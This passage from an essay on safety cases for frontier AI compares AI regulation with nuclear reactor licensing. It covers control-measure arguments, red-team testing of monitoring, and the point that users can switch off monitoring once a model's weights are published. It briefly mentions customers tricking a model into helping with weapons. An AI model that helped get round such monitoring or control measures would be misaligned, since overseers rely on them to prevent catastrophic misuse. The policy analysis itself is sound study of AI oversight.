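A safety case is a way to assemble such evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide it into four parts, which the developer in the example might fill in like this:

- **Scope:** customers reach the model only through the company's servers, with the monitoring on.
- **Objective:** the yearly chance of a critical harm is below 1 in 10,000.
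- **Argument:** attempts are rare, the monitoring stops nearly all of them, and few of the rest would succeed.
- **Evidence:** the results of the 30 attacking teams, the experiments with novices, and whatever supports the estimate of how often people will try.

The developer should also explain how confident it is in each claim and in the conclusion. The objective then states the level of safety, and the rest of the document shows how sure anyone can be that the model meets it.

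According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case must show that the system is safe enough, not just that the developer used the best available tests. That distinction is close to the one between reasonable assurance and the reasonable care that replaced it in SB 1047. The safety case must also justify the developer's own framework, whereas an Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed it. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, so the burden of proof is on the developer, as it is on an applicant for a reactor licence.

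*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer can make: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy although it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The developer in the example needs the argument about control measures, because its model can help with a weapon and a customer who claims to be researching vaccines might trick even a trustworthy model.

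On 28 September 2026 OpenAI called for companies to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents should ideally amount to safety cases, but calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI thinks it will be hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines cover training, not release.

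OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case, and any one of them to be able to veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This is stricter than the majority vote by which the AEC granted the Fermi construction permit, but all the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It still could not fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it relied heavily on isolating its models and cutting them off from the internet.

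Safety cases have critics in older industries too. Buhl and colleagues cite the complaint that they create a false sense of assurance, because a good one is very difficult to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI need rethinking. Anthropic researchers who sketched some in 2024 thought that a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was "probably infeasible". They hoped instead for a clear argument that others could check, ideally ending in an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. Reasonable assurance does not require more than that, but nobody has yet shown that a developer can produce a convincing bound for a highly capable model.

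### Unworkable, or a reason to wait

Some people conclude that a legal standard should not depend on evidence this weak. Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" and advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk estimates as background. They also warn that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. In the example, the developer could assume one serious attempt every ten years, and nobody could refute that assumption. A regulator that demanded proof of the figure might have to refuse every model, which would amount to a ban that no legislature had voted for. If it accepted the figure without proof, its approval would be little evidence that the model was safe.

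This is a serious problem for a standard expressed in probabilities, but less so for one expressed in words. The AEC licensed reactors for years before it had numerical criteria for emergency cooling or a method for calculating overall risk. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar sequence for AI. Legislators would start with broad principles, regulators and third parties would closely oversee how companies apply them, and more specific rules would follow as knowledge improves. The plan depends on regulators who can judge what a company shows them, and Schuett and colleagues say governments urgently need to build that capacity.

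The other answer is that weak evidence is a reason not to release the model. On this view, a developer that cannot provide reasonable assurance has failed to meet the standard, and its failure does not show that the standard is flawed. Nuclear law would have treated the Fermi reactor the same way.

AI companies have sometimes acted this way. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. In September it said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Anthropic delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that companies demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια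 και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Representative Greg Casar has the same doubts but draws a more radical conclusion, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams reports.

Waiting can put a company at a disadvantage. In remarks quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI complained that it had paused without knowing whether its competitors applied comparable standards. A law that bound every American company would remove much of that disadvantage, but not the part that comes from foreign competitors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asks Congress for mandatory safety rules. Spending on safety can also increase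 risk in a model of technology races that Hatz describes, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

The size of the worst harm probably decides which answer is better. At the pessimistic estimate of 1 in 5,000, the expected loss from a disaster that killed 1,000 people is $2.7 million a year. If we also assume that the model brings benefits of $50 million a year, a cost-benefit test favours releasing it despite the poor evidence. If the disaster could kill a million people, the expected loss is about $2.6 billion a year, and the same test favours waiting. Under a limit that ignores cost, the developer must wait in both cases until it can rule out a risk of 1 in 5,000.

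Waiting is also easier to defend when it will produce evidence. The developer might need three months to organise its 30 attacking teams, but it would then know much more about its monitoring. But it could wait for years without learning how often terrorists will try to use the model, so a wider safety margin is more useful than a delay for that part of the uncertainty.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

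People disagree more about the risks from AI than about those from reactors, and AI is harder to measure. An inspector can check the thickness of a reactor pipe without relying on the owner's word. Altman and Brockman would base their AI thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values because they come from its internal code.

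A reactor is also one machine at one site, while a model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. If the developer in the example publishes the file, users can switch off the monitoring, and the yearly chance of harm goes back to at least 1 in 2,000. Altman delayed an open model in July 2025 because, he said, OpenAI could not take it back once it was out, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*. A model that stays on the company's servers is easier to correct than a reactor, because the company can fix every copy in an afternoon without physical repairs.

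Reactor designers know what a reactor is for and can list the conditions it will operate in, but the developers of a general-purpose model can't make such a list because its users keep finding new uses for it. The number of people who try to misuse the model may also grow with its popularity. If serious attempts became four times as common, the same model with the same monitoring would see its risk rise from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000.

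People also modify models after release, so Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case includes a buffer. It covers one year of expected improvements in tools and prompting, and additional training that uses over 10% of the original computing power. The developer has to write a new safety case once a model goes past the buffer, whereas an American reactor's first operating licence can last 40 years.
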